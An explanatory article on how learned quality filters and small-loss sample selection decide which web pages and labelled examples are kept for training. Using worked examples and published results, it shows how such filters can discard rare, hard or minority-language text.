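# What Learned Quality Filters Remove from AI Training Data

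## What is a learned quality filter, and why can its losses go unnoticed?

A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, called its training corpus. Most of that text comes from the public web, usually through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month. Much of the archive is advertising, menus, keyword lists, garbled text or copies of other pages, so developers discard most of it before training.

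Developers use hand-written rules for part of the sorting and learned quality filters for much of the rest. A learned quality filter is a trained model, usually a small one, that scores documents so that developers can drop those with low scores. The practice is common because models trained on the remaining documents generally do better on standard tests. The worry is that, along with the junk, filters remove text that is difficult, unusual, or written by people whose writing differs from the filter's good examples.

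The pool is the large body of crawled text from which a filter selects, and the keep fraction is the share it keeps. Many filters also need a trusted set, a small collection of documents that developers treat as good (papers often call it the high-quality set). The number a filter gives a document is its quality score, though it measures only whatever the filter learned to detect. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which runs ten quality classifiers over a sample of Common Crawl, uses "quality" to mean predicted usefulness for training and warns that this is "not intrinsic document quality".

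### From crawl to corpus

FineWeb, a public corpus from the company Hugging Face, is a convenient example to follow. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports how much text was left after each main stage of filtering. The team started with 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. A program extracted the readable text from each page's HTML and left out most of the menus. A blocklist of web addresses removed adult sites. A language identifier then scored each page for English, and the team removed pages that scored below 0.65. Next, rules from an earlier corpus, MassiveText, removed text with faults such as heavy repetition. About 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) remained.

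Removing near-copies cut this to 20 trillion tokens. The method compares pages by their overlapping runs of five words, looks for pages at least 75% alike, and keeps one page from each cluster. More rules followed, including one that drops a page if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters. That rule catches navigation lists, but it would also catch a fair amount of verse. The remaining 15 trillion tokens make up FineWeb. The team applied a learned filter only after these steps. It cut the 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, which were released separately as FineWeb-Edu.

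Other developers arrange the steps differently. The newest full account is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the company Reflection, which started with 245 billion raw pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. Reflection then sorted these into mathematics, code, science and general English, and applied separate quality rules to each. Excluding non-English text, the data shrank from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion after Reflection removed near-copies, to 19.5 trillion after hand-written rules, and to 9.7 trillion after learned filters, which it did not use on mathematics.

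### Four kinds of scorer

Albalak and colleagues describe every selection method as having two parts: a function that assigns each document a value, and a mechanism that uses the value to decide what to select. Both affect what a filter loses.

Most of the other filters derive from the one behind OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used Wikipedia, a collection of books from the web, and WebText as their trusted set. WebText consists of pages linked in Reddit posts that had some approval from other users. The contrasting examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl. Their program turned each document into a list of word counts. Logistic regression then found a weight for each entry in the list, and the score was the weighted sum, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1.

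For the decision they used a random draw. A page stayed if it met this condition:

`np.random.pareto(9) > 1 − score`

A draw from this function exceeds a number x with probability 1/(1 + x)⁹. The filter keeps a page with score s if the draw exceeds 1 − s, so the page's chance of being kept is 1/(2 − s)⁹. A page with a score of 1 always stays. At 0.9 the chance is about 42%, at 0.5 about 1 in 38, and at 0 it is 1 in 512. Brown and colleagues used a random draw because they wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some documents unlike the trusted set. If a thousand useful pages of some unfamiliar kind all score near zero, only about two get through. *AboutMe* (2024), an audit of English filters, finds that regression-based classifiers give most Common Crawl pages low scores.

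Filtering and deduplication together cut GPT-3's crawl from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of its original size. Deduplication removed only about a tenth of the data it was applied to, so the filter did nearly all of the cutting. How much the filter removes depends on the exponent. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced an open corpus, tested a similar classifier and found that an exponent of 9 kept 6.0% of documents, while an exponent of 3 kept 23.9%. It used 3 because that produced a corpus of the size needed. OpenAI released neither the data nor the filter, as *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) points out, so outside researchers who study "the GPT-3 filter" are studying reconstructions. The reconstruction in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) uses 240 million words of trusted text and the same amount of raw crawl.

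*DataComp-LM*, or DCLM, also trains a classifier to separate trusted text from ordinary web text, but with different examples. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) started with a pool of 240 trillion tokens and applied rules and deduplication before the learned filter. Their classifier uses fastText, a lightweight tool that averages learned vectors for a page's words and short word sequences, then feeds the result to a linear classifier. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half trusted and half ordinary. The trusted half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of mostly machine-written instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The ordinary half was a random sample of web pages that had already passed the rules.

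Li and colleagues ranked the documents by score, kept the top 10%, and discarded the rest, with no lower-scoring documents kept at random. They also tried keeping 15% and 20%, but both gave lower averages on their main set of benchmarks. The resulting dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original pool. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the standard recipe: train a classifier on equal numbers of trusted and pool documents, score the pool, and keep the top fraction. An ideal classifier trained this way ranks a page by how much more probable it is in the trusted set than in the pool.

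FineWeb-Edu starts from a language model's ratings rather than a trusted set of this kind. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points criterion by criterion. Running such a large model on all of FineWeb would have cost far too much, so they trained a small one to imitate it. An existing embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a linear regression learned to predict the rating from that list. They trained the regression on 410,000 of the ratings and used the other 50,000 to check it. They then rounded its predictions to whole numbers and kept pages that scored 3 or higher.

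In the rating prompt, Penedo and colleagues told the large model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. An excellent page on graduate-level algebra can therefore score badly even when the filter works as intended. The threshold of 3 is also strict. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many.

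Perplexity filtering, the oldest of the four methods, needs no contrasting examples. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a passage of N tokens, it is the exponential of −(1/N) Σ log p, where p is the probability the model gives each token based on the ones before it. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) trained a simple model on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages, using runs of five tokens, and computed the perplexity of web pages under it. It then split each language's pages into three equal parts, the head (lowest perplexity), the middle and the tail (highest).

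Well-written journalism fell in the head. But Wenzek and colleagues also found valid text in the tail, such as blog comments in a spoken style and specialist forums full of jargon, because its vocabulary was far from Wikipedia's. They decided not to delete any text based on its score. Users of their pipeline can still choose to do so, and keeping only the head discards two thirds of the pages, because the head is defined as one third of them.

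### What recent models use

All of these designs are still in use, though the recent pipelines below use cut-offs and repeat rates instead of GPT-3's random selection. The FineWeb-Edu recipe has the most visible successors. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an almost exact rebuild, which reused the prompt but replaced Llama 3 with an openly licensed rater because the developers did not want the conditions in Meta's licence. They scored all 24.5 billion FineWeb documents. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a bilingual model with 102 billion parameters, for which Upstage used a 0-to-5 scorer for school-level content and tightened the threshold as training proceeded. *Gaperon* (2025), an English and French model suite, draws on FineWeb-Edu and on a second web corpus that its developers scored with their own classifier, trained on 500,000 machine-labelled documents.

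Some developers no longer apply a single cutoff to a single quality score. *Olmo 3* (2025) filters pages within each topic, so a page on sport is compared with other pages on sport, and the best pages can appear up to seven times in the training data. *CuraWeb* (2026) scores writing, coherence, completeness and safety separately, and removes any document that falls below the threshold on any one of them. Perplexity remains in use mainly through RedPajama-v2, a public corpus that includes the CCNet labels. The experiments in *UltraX* (2026) sample from its head, middle and tail alike.

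| Pipeline | Basis of the score | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | resemblance to instructions and explanations | top 10% of documents |
| Penedo and colleagues | imitated 0–5 ratings | 1.3 of 15 trillion tokens (9%) |
| *Gaperon* | imitated ratings | top 10% of documents |
| *Olmo 3* | quality score within each topic | all but the bottom 40% |
| *Solar Open Technical Report* | 0–5 educational score | top 50%, later top 35% |
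| *CuraWeb* | four separate scores | 23.2 of 34.2 billion documents (68%) |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | imitated keep-or-drop judgments | top 45% of English web tokens |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because earlier steps had already removed different amounts from each pool. Still, the spread from 9% to 68% suggests there is no settled view of how much of the web to keep.

The scorers also disagree about which pages those are. Reflection's engineers tested the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers against their own judgments, measuring how often each ranked a good page above a bad one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On a small set of deliberately tricky pages, DCLM's classifier scored 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's 0.52. On an ordinary sample of web pages, they scored 0.60 and 0.66. Reflection's labels reflect one company's idea of quality, and neither public classifier was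 built to match them. Still, two filters that both raise benchmark scores can evidently disagree with the same judge about many individual pages.

### Why the losses stay hidden

To judge whether a filter removes the wrong data, we need to distinguish four categories. Noise is data that teaches a model nothing useful or something false, such as spam, garbled text or wrong labels. A hard example is correct and useful, but a model is slow to learn it, as might happen with a terse mathematical proof. A rare example is correct and useful, but similar examples seldom appear in the data. A repair guide for an obsolete loom is one such example. Minority text is text by or about a social group, or in a language variety, that makes up a small share of the pool. These categories overlap, and minority text can be noise like any other text.

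A false rejection is the removal of a document that would have been useful. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, reports that its first fastText filter removed legitimate short texts along with the advertising and gambling pages it was meant to catch. The developers noticed and rebuilt the filter. But some false rejection is unavoidable, because a filter that keeps 10% of a pool must reject useful pages whenever more than 10% of the pool is useful. The important question is then how the false rejections are distributed across different kinds of page.

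Suppose a pool has 900 pages in standard language (600 useful, 300 junk) and 90 pages of minority text (60 useful, 30 junk). The filter keeps 50% of the useful standard pages and 5% of the standard junk, but only 10% of the useful minority pages and 1% of the minority junk.

| Kind of page | In the pool | Kept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, useful | 600 | 300 |
| Standard, junk | 300 | 15 |
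| Minority, useful | 60 | 6 |
| Minority, junk | 30 | 0.3 |

The filter keeps about 321 pages, and 306 of them (95%) are useful, compared with 67% in the pool. A curator who reads a hundred of the kept pages will conclude that the filter works very well, and by that test it does. But the filter has removed 54 of the 60 useful minority pages, and minority text has shrunk from 9% of the pool to 2% of the corpus.

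Suppose the curator now checks the two groups separately. Of the standard pages that were kept, 300 of 315 are useful, and of the minority pages, 6 of 6.3 are useful, or 95% in both cases. The two groups look equally clean because junk makes up the same share of what the filter lets through in each. The curator can't tell from the kept pages that the filter removed a larger share of the useful minority pages.

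A low share of minority text in the filtered corpus doesn't prove that the filter was biased, because the original pool may have contained little of it. A second pool might have the same 900 standard pages but only 18 minority pages, 12 of them useful. A filter that keeps 50% of useful pages and 5% of junk in both groups would leave 300 useful and 15 junk standard pages, along with 6 useful and 0.3 junk minority pages, which is the same corpus as before. The first filter removed 54 useful minority pages, while this one removed 6, at the same rate as useful standard pages. Studying the surviving pages can't reveal which case occurred, because the two cases differ only in the pages that were removed.

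A single overall figure hides the loss almost as well, even when it counts the rejected pages. In the first pool, the filter keeps 306 of 660 useful pages, or 46%. If it had treated minority pages like the rest, it would have kept 50%. That four-point gap is easy to attribute to chance or the choice of threshold. To detect the loss, someone has to sample the pool before filtering, label each page by usefulness and group, and compare the share of useful pages kept in each group, which is 10% for minority pages and 50% for the rest.

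The accuracy figures that developers publish for their filters mostly measure how well a small model copies a larger one, so they reveal little about whether a filter discards good pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 82% on its validation pages using F1, a measure that counts both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions, but the correct answers were Llama's own ratings. The final Turkish filter in *MoganBert-TR* agreed with its larger teacher model on 94.4% of documents while running about 90 times faster. If a teacher model underrates some kind of page, a small model that copies it accurately will underrate it too, and the agreement will stay high. Checking filters against human ratings may not solve this, since Li and colleagues found that people's judgments of quality were of limited value for picking out good training data.

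Examining the removed text can overturn a curator's assumptions. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 snapshots together, which cut about 90% of the text from the oldest ones. This barely helped, so they took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the text they had kept and another on the text they had removed, after clearing the removed text of copies within itself. The model trained on the removed text was better. When they inspected the kept text, they found that it had more advertisements and more incoherent lists of keywords than the removed text.

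Reflection's engineers ran a comparable check on hand-written rules by applying the standard MassiveText-style rules to the mathematics, science and code pages that their own pipeline had selected. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each field, about 1.8 trillion in total.

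## Why would a scorer mistake a rare or hard example for noise?

Counting false rejections requires knowing which rejected examples were good. That is hard to establish for web pages, but researchers can do it with image classifiers. They take reliably labeled images, change some of the labels on purpose, and keep a list of the changes. After training a network on the altered collection, they can check every example that a selection method discarded against the list. The most popular methods discard examples that are difficult for the network, and the experiments show fairly precisely when this fails.

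### Keeping the examples with low loss

A classifier gives each image a probability for every class. Its loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the label in the dataset. For an image labeled "cat", the loss is about 0.1 if the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 3 if it gives "cat" a probability of 0.05. Small-loss selection keeps training examples with low loss, assuming that a high loss signals a wrong label.

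The assumption that a high loss signals a wrong label rests on the order in which networks learn. A large network can eventually memorise every label it sees, including the wrong ones. But it first learns patterns that many images share, and a wrong label usually goes against those patterns. So in the first few epochs (passes through the data), correctly labelled images tend to have lower losses than mislabelled ones.

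*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a widely used procedure. It trains two networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each network computes its loss on a batch of 128 images and passes the low-loss ones to the other network, which learns only from those. At first both networks use the whole batch. Over ten epochs, the share falls steadily to the proportion of labels that are correct, which is assumed to be known. If half the labels are wrong, each network ends up learning from half of each batch.

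The two networks exchange selections to keep errors from building up. When a single network trains on its own selections, a mislabelled image that is selected once will have a lower loss next time, because the network has now trained on it, and so it is selected again. Two networks that started differently make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

Co-teaching worked well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose classes are about equally common. With half the labels randomised, ordinary training reached 66% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, and Co-teaching reached 91%. With 20% randomised, Co-teaching raised accuracy from 94% to 97%.

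Co-teaching requires knowing how many labels are wrong. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) estimates this from the losses. After a warm-up on all the data, it fits two overlapping bell curves, one for the low losses and one for the high ones (a two-component Gaussian mixture). It estimates the probability that an image's label is correct as the probability that its loss came from the lower curve. Suppose the curves are equally large, with centres at 0.2 and 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. An image with a loss of 0.5 has an estimated 95% chance of being correctly labelled, and one with a loss of 1.5 has a 12% chance. The usual cutoff for treating a label as correct is 50%.

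DivideMix also trains two networks that sort the data for each other, but it keeps training on the rejected images. It replaces their labels with new ones, which it guesses by averaging the two networks' predictions. By contrast, developers don't train on the pages a web filter removes.

### What the theory guarantees

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, derived conditions under which a correct label must have a lower loss than a wrong one. If the probability that an image of true class i has the label j depends only on the two classes, we can write it as T(i, j). An ideal network, which minimises the expected loss on the mislabelled data, then gives label j a probability of exactly T(i, j) for an image of class i, because that is how often such images have that label.

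A correctly labelled cat therefore has a loss of −log T(cat, cat), while a dog labelled "cat" has a loss of −log T(dog, cat). The cat's loss is lower whenever a cat is more likely than a dog to get the label "cat". The full condition is that T(i, i) exceeds both T(i, j) and T(j, i) for every other class j.

This guarantee compares only images with the same label. Its condition can still hold when 45% of cats are labelled "dog" and only 40% of trucks are labelled "truck", with the other trucks split evenly between two other labels. But the ideal network's loss would then be −log 0.45, or 0.80, on a cat labelled "dog" and −log 0.40, or 0.92, on a correctly labelled truck. A single cutoff between these values would keep the mislabelled cat and reject the correctly labelled truck.

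Class size hasn't mattered so far because the ideal network is as accurate on rare classes as on common ones, but it does matter for real networks. A second theorem extends the guarantee to any network whose probabilities are close enough to the ideal ones, meaning within half the gap between the two rates, such as T(cat, cat) and T(dog, cat). A network trained on 5,000 cats and 50 otters will probably get that close on cats long before it does on otters.

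### When some classes are rare

In the meantime, the network will misclassify many otters. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of small-loss selection to this stage. Networks learn to recognise common classes first and tend to assign rare-class images to them, so a correctly labelled otter has a high loss. A cat mislabelled "dog" may well have a lower loss, because the network already gives "dog" a fair probability for furry, four-legged animals. Once the method has rejected the otters, the network doesn't train on them, so their losses stay high.

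This mistake can remove most of a rare class. Suppose a collection has 450 images of cats, 450 of dogs and 100 of otters. The otters are all labelled correctly, but 90 cats are labelled as dogs and 90 dogs as cats, which makes 180 errors. The curator knows that roughly a fifth of the labels are wrong and drops the 200 images with the highest losses. Those 200 include 80 otters and 120 mislabelled cats and dogs.

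| | Before | After one cutoff for all | After dropping 20% of each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cats and dogs | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Mislabelled cats and dogs | 180 | 60 | 0 |
| Correct otters | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Share of labels that are correct | 82% | 92.5% | 100% |

With one cutoff, 20 otters remain and 60 mislabelled images stay in. The labels are still more accurate overall than before, so a curator who checks only overall accuracy will think the filter worked. The last column shows the best case for dropping the worst 20% of images under each label separately instead. This removes 90 "cats", 90 "dogs" and 20 "otters", which keeps 80 otters and can remove all 180 errors.

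Real selections can be more lopsided than this. In *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) cut the digits 0 to 4 in MNIST to 1% of their usual number, so that they made up roughly 1% of the training images. They then changed between 10% and 40% of the labels. Those five digits made up between 0.05% and 0.12% of the images that Co-teaching selected, about a tenth of their share of the training images or less.

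The effect on accuracy depends on how unequal the classes are. In *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2022) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They removed images so that each class was smaller than the one before. When the largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest, the smallest has 50 images. They then changed 20% or 50% of the labels and recorded each method's best accuracy during training.

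| Wrong labels | Largest class relative to smallest | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 times | 76.9% | 78.5% | 91.0% |
| 20% | 50 times | 65.4% | 45.9% | 83.1% |
| 20% | 100 times | 60.8% | 39.6% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 10 times | 65.8% | 34.6% | 86.0% |
| 50% | 50 times | 48.8% | 23.6% | 69.7% |
| 50% | 100 times | 39.7% | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Co-teaching helped slightly in the mildest case and did serious harm in all the others. DivideMix lost accuracy as the classes became more unequal, but it stayed well ahead of ordinary training. The two methods differ in several ways, so the table can't show which difference explains DivideMix's better results. One plausible explanation is that DivideMix keeps the rejected images.

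The most detailed account of what gets rejected comes from medicine. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, December 2025) compared ten methods on seven sets of medical images. One set has 7,008 training images of skin lesions in seven classes, one of which is much larger than the others. Ma and colleagues changed 20% of the labels, using a trained network to choose plausible wrong labels so that the errors would look like real confusions.

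Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled images of the largest class. For two of the small classes, it discarded every correctly labelled image early in training and then scored zero on both. The correct images in those classes had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images in the whole collection. Ordinary training, which made no adjustment for the wrong labels, averaged 80% accuracy over its last five epochs, compared with 73% for Co-teaching.

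When 50% of the labels were wrong, Co-teaching had a higher average than ordinary training, 66% against 55%. Someone who looked only at the average would have chosen Co-teaching, even though it was better on the large class but still worse on most kinds of lesion.

These datasets differ in more than their class sizes, so Ma and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, using tissue images in nine classes of roughly equal size. When they changed 20% of the labels, co-teaching beat ordinary training on every class. They then removed images until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. Co-teaching still had higher overall accuracy, 88% against 83%, but it did worse than ordinary training on the small classes. This is good evidence that rarity itself is part of the cause.

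Unequal classes don't always lead to failure, though. Co-teaching beat ordinary training on datasets of blood cells and abdominal scans, which also have unequal classes, at the same 20% error rate. The rare classes in those datasets may be easier to recognise.

Co-teaching did worse on labeling mistakes that people had really made than on errors an experimenter had added. In one set of retinal photographs, community health workers labeled the training images and experts labeled the test images. Co-teaching failed completely on two of the five grades of disease. On a larger retinal set, it classified 62% of the test images correctly but failed on every class except one.

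### Selecting class by class

Since losses are comparable only under the same label, the obvious fix is to rank images within each label. Gui and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with classes of equal size, averaging each image's loss over many epochs because the loss fluctuates from one epoch to the next. When every class had the same error rate, ranking within labels made almost no difference. But when they mislabeled images only as similar classes, such as trucks as cars, some classes had many errors and others had none. At the highest error rate in that setting, selecting by average loss alone gave a set with 92.0% correct labels, and ranking within each label raised this to 95.0%. So a single cutoff can do harm even when no class is rare, if error rates differ between classes.

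The gain can be much larger when some classes are rare. Zhang and colleagues compared fitting a separate pair of bell curves to each class with fitting one pair to all classes. They used CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, and made the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest. With 20% wrong labels, accuracy was 43.9% with separate pairs and 20.3% with a single pair. The gap was smaller with 50% wrong labels, where accuracy was 36.5% with separate pairs and 33.3% with a single pair.

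Oddly, the repair matters much less when there are more errors to find. Removing another part of the method, a term that discourages the network from always predicting common classes, caused a similar collapse at 20% and hardly any change at 50%. That suggests training was unstable in the 20% setting, so I put more weight on the direction of the result than on the size of the 23.6-point gap.

Wei and colleagues replace the loss with a measure of distance. They average the network's internal representations of all the images with a given label, and trust the images closest to that average. They then measure how often a correctly labelled image ranks ahead of a mislabelled one, which would be 50% by chance. With half the labels wrong, the method still did worse on rare classes, scoring 74% for classes with fewer than 20 images and 92% for those with more than 100.

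Ranking within labels has drawbacks too. In the invented example, it discarded 20 correctly labelled otters because it removed a fifth of every class, even though the otters had no errors. Fitting bell curves to each class avoids a fixed quota, but Wei and colleagues note that a two-curve model tends to find a "noisy" group even in clean data. Ranking within labels also doesn't help a hard example in a common class. A cat photographed from behind is ranked against 449 other images labelled "cat", most of them easier, and it may have a higher loss than a mislabelled dog.

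### Why one example can matter

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman argues mathematically that losing a few odd examples can do considerable harm. He treats data as a mixture of many small subpopulations, such as cats from behind or cats in snow. A few are common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a long-tailed distribution. In any training set, many of the rare subpopulations will appear exactly once.

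A learner can't tell whether a single strange example is a one-off that will never matter again or the only sample of a subpopulation that makes up, say, one in 10,000 future cases. Let τ be the expected frequency, in new data, of a subpopulation that appeared once in training. In Feldman's basic model, a learner's error rate is at least the best achievable rate plus τ times the number of once-seen training examples that it gets wrong.

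Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 training images are the only ones of their kind, and τ is 1 in 10,000. A learner that gets all 2,000 wrong has an error rate at least 20 percentage points above the best possible, because each one contributes a hundredth of a point. The learner does best to memorise them all, even though some will turn out to be useless or mislabelled.

Memorisation here means the probability that a model gives an example its label when that example is in the training data, minus the probability when only that example is left out. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated this by training thousands of networks on random subsets of standard image collections. Some of the highly memorised images were mislabelled or ambiguous, but many others were unusual but correctly labelled. Removing the highly memorised images lowered accuracy on new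 images.

How much this matters depends on how similar the subpopulations are. If a network can learn to recognize cats from behind using images of cats from the front, it loses little when the only rear view is removed. Feldman's bound is strongest when nothing else in the data teaches the same thing. The same may be true of some rare texts, such as the only detailed account of an obscure craft, though the theorem concerns labels and wasn't derived for language models.

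### Telling rare, hard and mislabelled apart

An example's history during training can help show why it is difficult, which a single high loss doesn't. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) recorded the probability that a model gave to each example's label after every epoch. The average of these probabilities is the model's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. The probabilities stayed high for easy examples. Training on the third of the data with the most variable probabilities improved results on unfamiliar test sets. Examples whose probabilities stayed low were often mislabelled.

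Tracking a model's confidence on each example during training separates the examples it is unsure about from those it never learns. This doesn't show whether an example in the second group is noise, because the model's confidence can also stay low on a correct example of a very rare kind.

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, compare how quickly a network forgets mislabelled and rare examples. They split the data at random into two halves and train a network on the first half until it has learned the labels. Then they continue training on the second half alone and record when the network starts to get each first-half example wrong. It forgets mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones more slowly. This makes sense because the second half contains many ordinary cats labelled "cat", which contradict a cat labelled "dog", but little that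 contradicts a rare, correctly labelled otter.

Xia and colleagues instead run the test during selection. They average an image's recent losses and subtract a bonus, which is larger if the method has seldom selected that image, so the method occasionally trains on images with high losses. An image whose loss then falls was probably rare, while one whose loss stays high was probably mislabelled. In the MNIST experiment with the five scarce digits, this raised their share of the selected images to between 0.3% and 0.6%. Accuracy at the lowest error rate was nearly 30 points higher than with the other methods, although the scarce digits were still under-selected.

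All of these methods require training repeatedly on the same examples, which is practical for 50,000 small photographs. Doing the same for billions of web pages would take far more computation, and language models are trained on many pages only once or a few times anyway.

### From image labels to web text

Perplexity filters are the filters most similar to small-loss selection. The logarithm of a document's perplexity is the language model's average loss per token, so removing the pages with the highest perplexity means removing those with the highest average loss. A few unfamiliar words can raise a page's perplexity substantially. Suppose a page has 100 tokens, each with a loss of 3. Its perplexity is e³, or about 20. Replacing ten of them with specialist terms that each have a loss of 12 raises the average to 3.9 and the perplexity to about 49, although the other 90 tokens are as predictable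 as before.

Unlike a mislabelled image, a web page has no separate label that someone could correct. The model predicts the page's own words, and surprising words needn't be mistakes. The model in a filter such as CCNet has also finished training before it scores anything so, unlike with the otters, rejecting one page can't make similar pages look worse. But the filter can still mistake an unusual page for noise, because garbled text and a competent page on an unfamiliar subject can both have high perplexity.

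The specialist forums in CCNet's tail were one example of this. Later training experiments suggest that some less predictable text is worth keeping. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023) ranked web text by perplexity and trained models on different parts of the ranking. Models trained on the middle of the ranking did best, and could beat a model trained on all the data while using as little as 30% of it. Keeping only the most predictable text worked poorly. These results count against filters that simply prefer low perplexity, but they also support removing the most surprising text.

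Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, found that the best perplexity range to keep depends on the corpus. They used a model with 125 million parameters to score documents and select training data for a model with 3 billion. Keeping the documents with the highest perplexity worked best for the Pile, a mixture of books, papers, code and web pages, while keeping the middle of the range worked best for Dolma, which is mostly web pages. Both choices improved average scores on standard tests. They also tended to raise the share of general web text and reduce that of specialised material such as code and scientific papers. Specialised text can evidently be easy to predict, so keeping high-perplexity documents instead of low-perplexity ones doesn't necessarily protect it.

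The classifiers behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu don't measure a page's loss, so either could give a low score to a page with low loss or a high score to a page with high loss. The failures of Co-teaching are therefore not direct evidence against them. But a single cutoff causes the same problem wherever the scores come from. If good pages of one kind score lower than bad pages of another, any cutoff between their scores will remove the good pages and keep the bad ones.

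## Does a filter select pages that resemble its trusted examples?

One would expect classifiers like GPT-3's and DCLM's to keep pages that resemble their trusted sets. A common justification for such classifiers is that developers would train on the trusted set itself if it were large enough, but it isn't, so they use a classifier to find more text of the same kind on the web.

Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple and Oxford tested this idea in a study posted in October 2025 and revised in June 2026 for the machine-learning conference ICML. They found that a strict filter keeps pages that resemble one part of the trusted set and discards pages that resemble the rest.

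### The score is a ratio

Let p(x) be the share of the trusted set that consists of pages of kind x, and q(x) the share of the pool. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 trusted pages and 1,000 pool pages. The classifier sees about 1,000 × p(x) trusted pages of kind x and 1,000 × q(x) pool pages of the same kind. If it can't tell those pages apart, the best score it can give them is the fraction that came from the trusted set:

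`score(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))`

Cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, reaches its minimum at this value, as *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) notes in a different application. If r(x) is the ratio p(x)/q(x), dividing the top and bottom of the formula by q(x) gives r/(r + 1), which rises with r. A ratio of 1 gives a score of 0.5, and a ratio of 4 gives 0.8. Ranking pages by score therefore ranks them by how much more common their kind is in the trusted set than in the pool.

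Training on unequal numbers of trusted and pool pages changes the pages' scores but not their ranking. With twice as many pool pages as trusted pages, the score becomes r/(r + 2), and the same pages remain in the top 10%.

The ratio does not measure usefulness. The pool half of the training data also includes good pages, so an excellent page can get a low score because pages like it make up a larger share of the web than of the trusted set.

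### An example with three kinds of page

Suppose a trusted set and a pool both contain only exercises, explanations and discussions, in different proportions.

| Kind of page | Share of trusted set | Share of pool | Ratio | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 5% | 1% | 5 | 0.83 |
| Explanations | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Discussions | 45% | 59% | 0.76 | 0.43 |

Exercises rank first, although they are only 5% of the trusted set. A filter that keeps 1% of the pool keeps only exercises, so it drops the kinds of page that make up the other 95% of the trusted set. A filter that keeps 10%, as DCLM's does, also keeps explanations but still drops all discussions, which are nearly half of the trusted set.

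The next table shows what each filter would keep if it chose at random among pages with equal scores. The last column gives the share of the data that a curator would have to replace with other kinds of page to match the trusted set's proportions.

| Data | Exercises | Explanations | Discussions | Share to swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted set | 5% | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| Whole pool | 1% | 40% | 59% | 14% |
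| Top 80% of pool | 1% | 50% | 49% | 4% |
| Top 10% of pool | 10% | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Top 1% of pool | 100% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

A light filter makes the data more like the trusted set because it removes some of the surplus discussions, but a strict filter leaves the data less like the trusted set than the unfiltered pool was.

Exercises are the rarest kind in both collections, yet they survive every cut. Rarity alone therefore doesn't get a page removed here, whereas in small-loss selection it could get the otters removed. A page is at risk when its kind is rarer in the trusted set than in the pool. Suppose repair guides for old looms are one in 10,000 pages of the pool and one in 100,000 of the trusted set. Their ratio is 0.1 and their score is 0.09, far below discussions. If the curator had happened to include enough of them to make up one in 1,000 trusted pages, the ratio would be 10 and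 the guides would outrank everything else. The score of minority text likewise depends heavily on how much of it the curator put in the trusted set.

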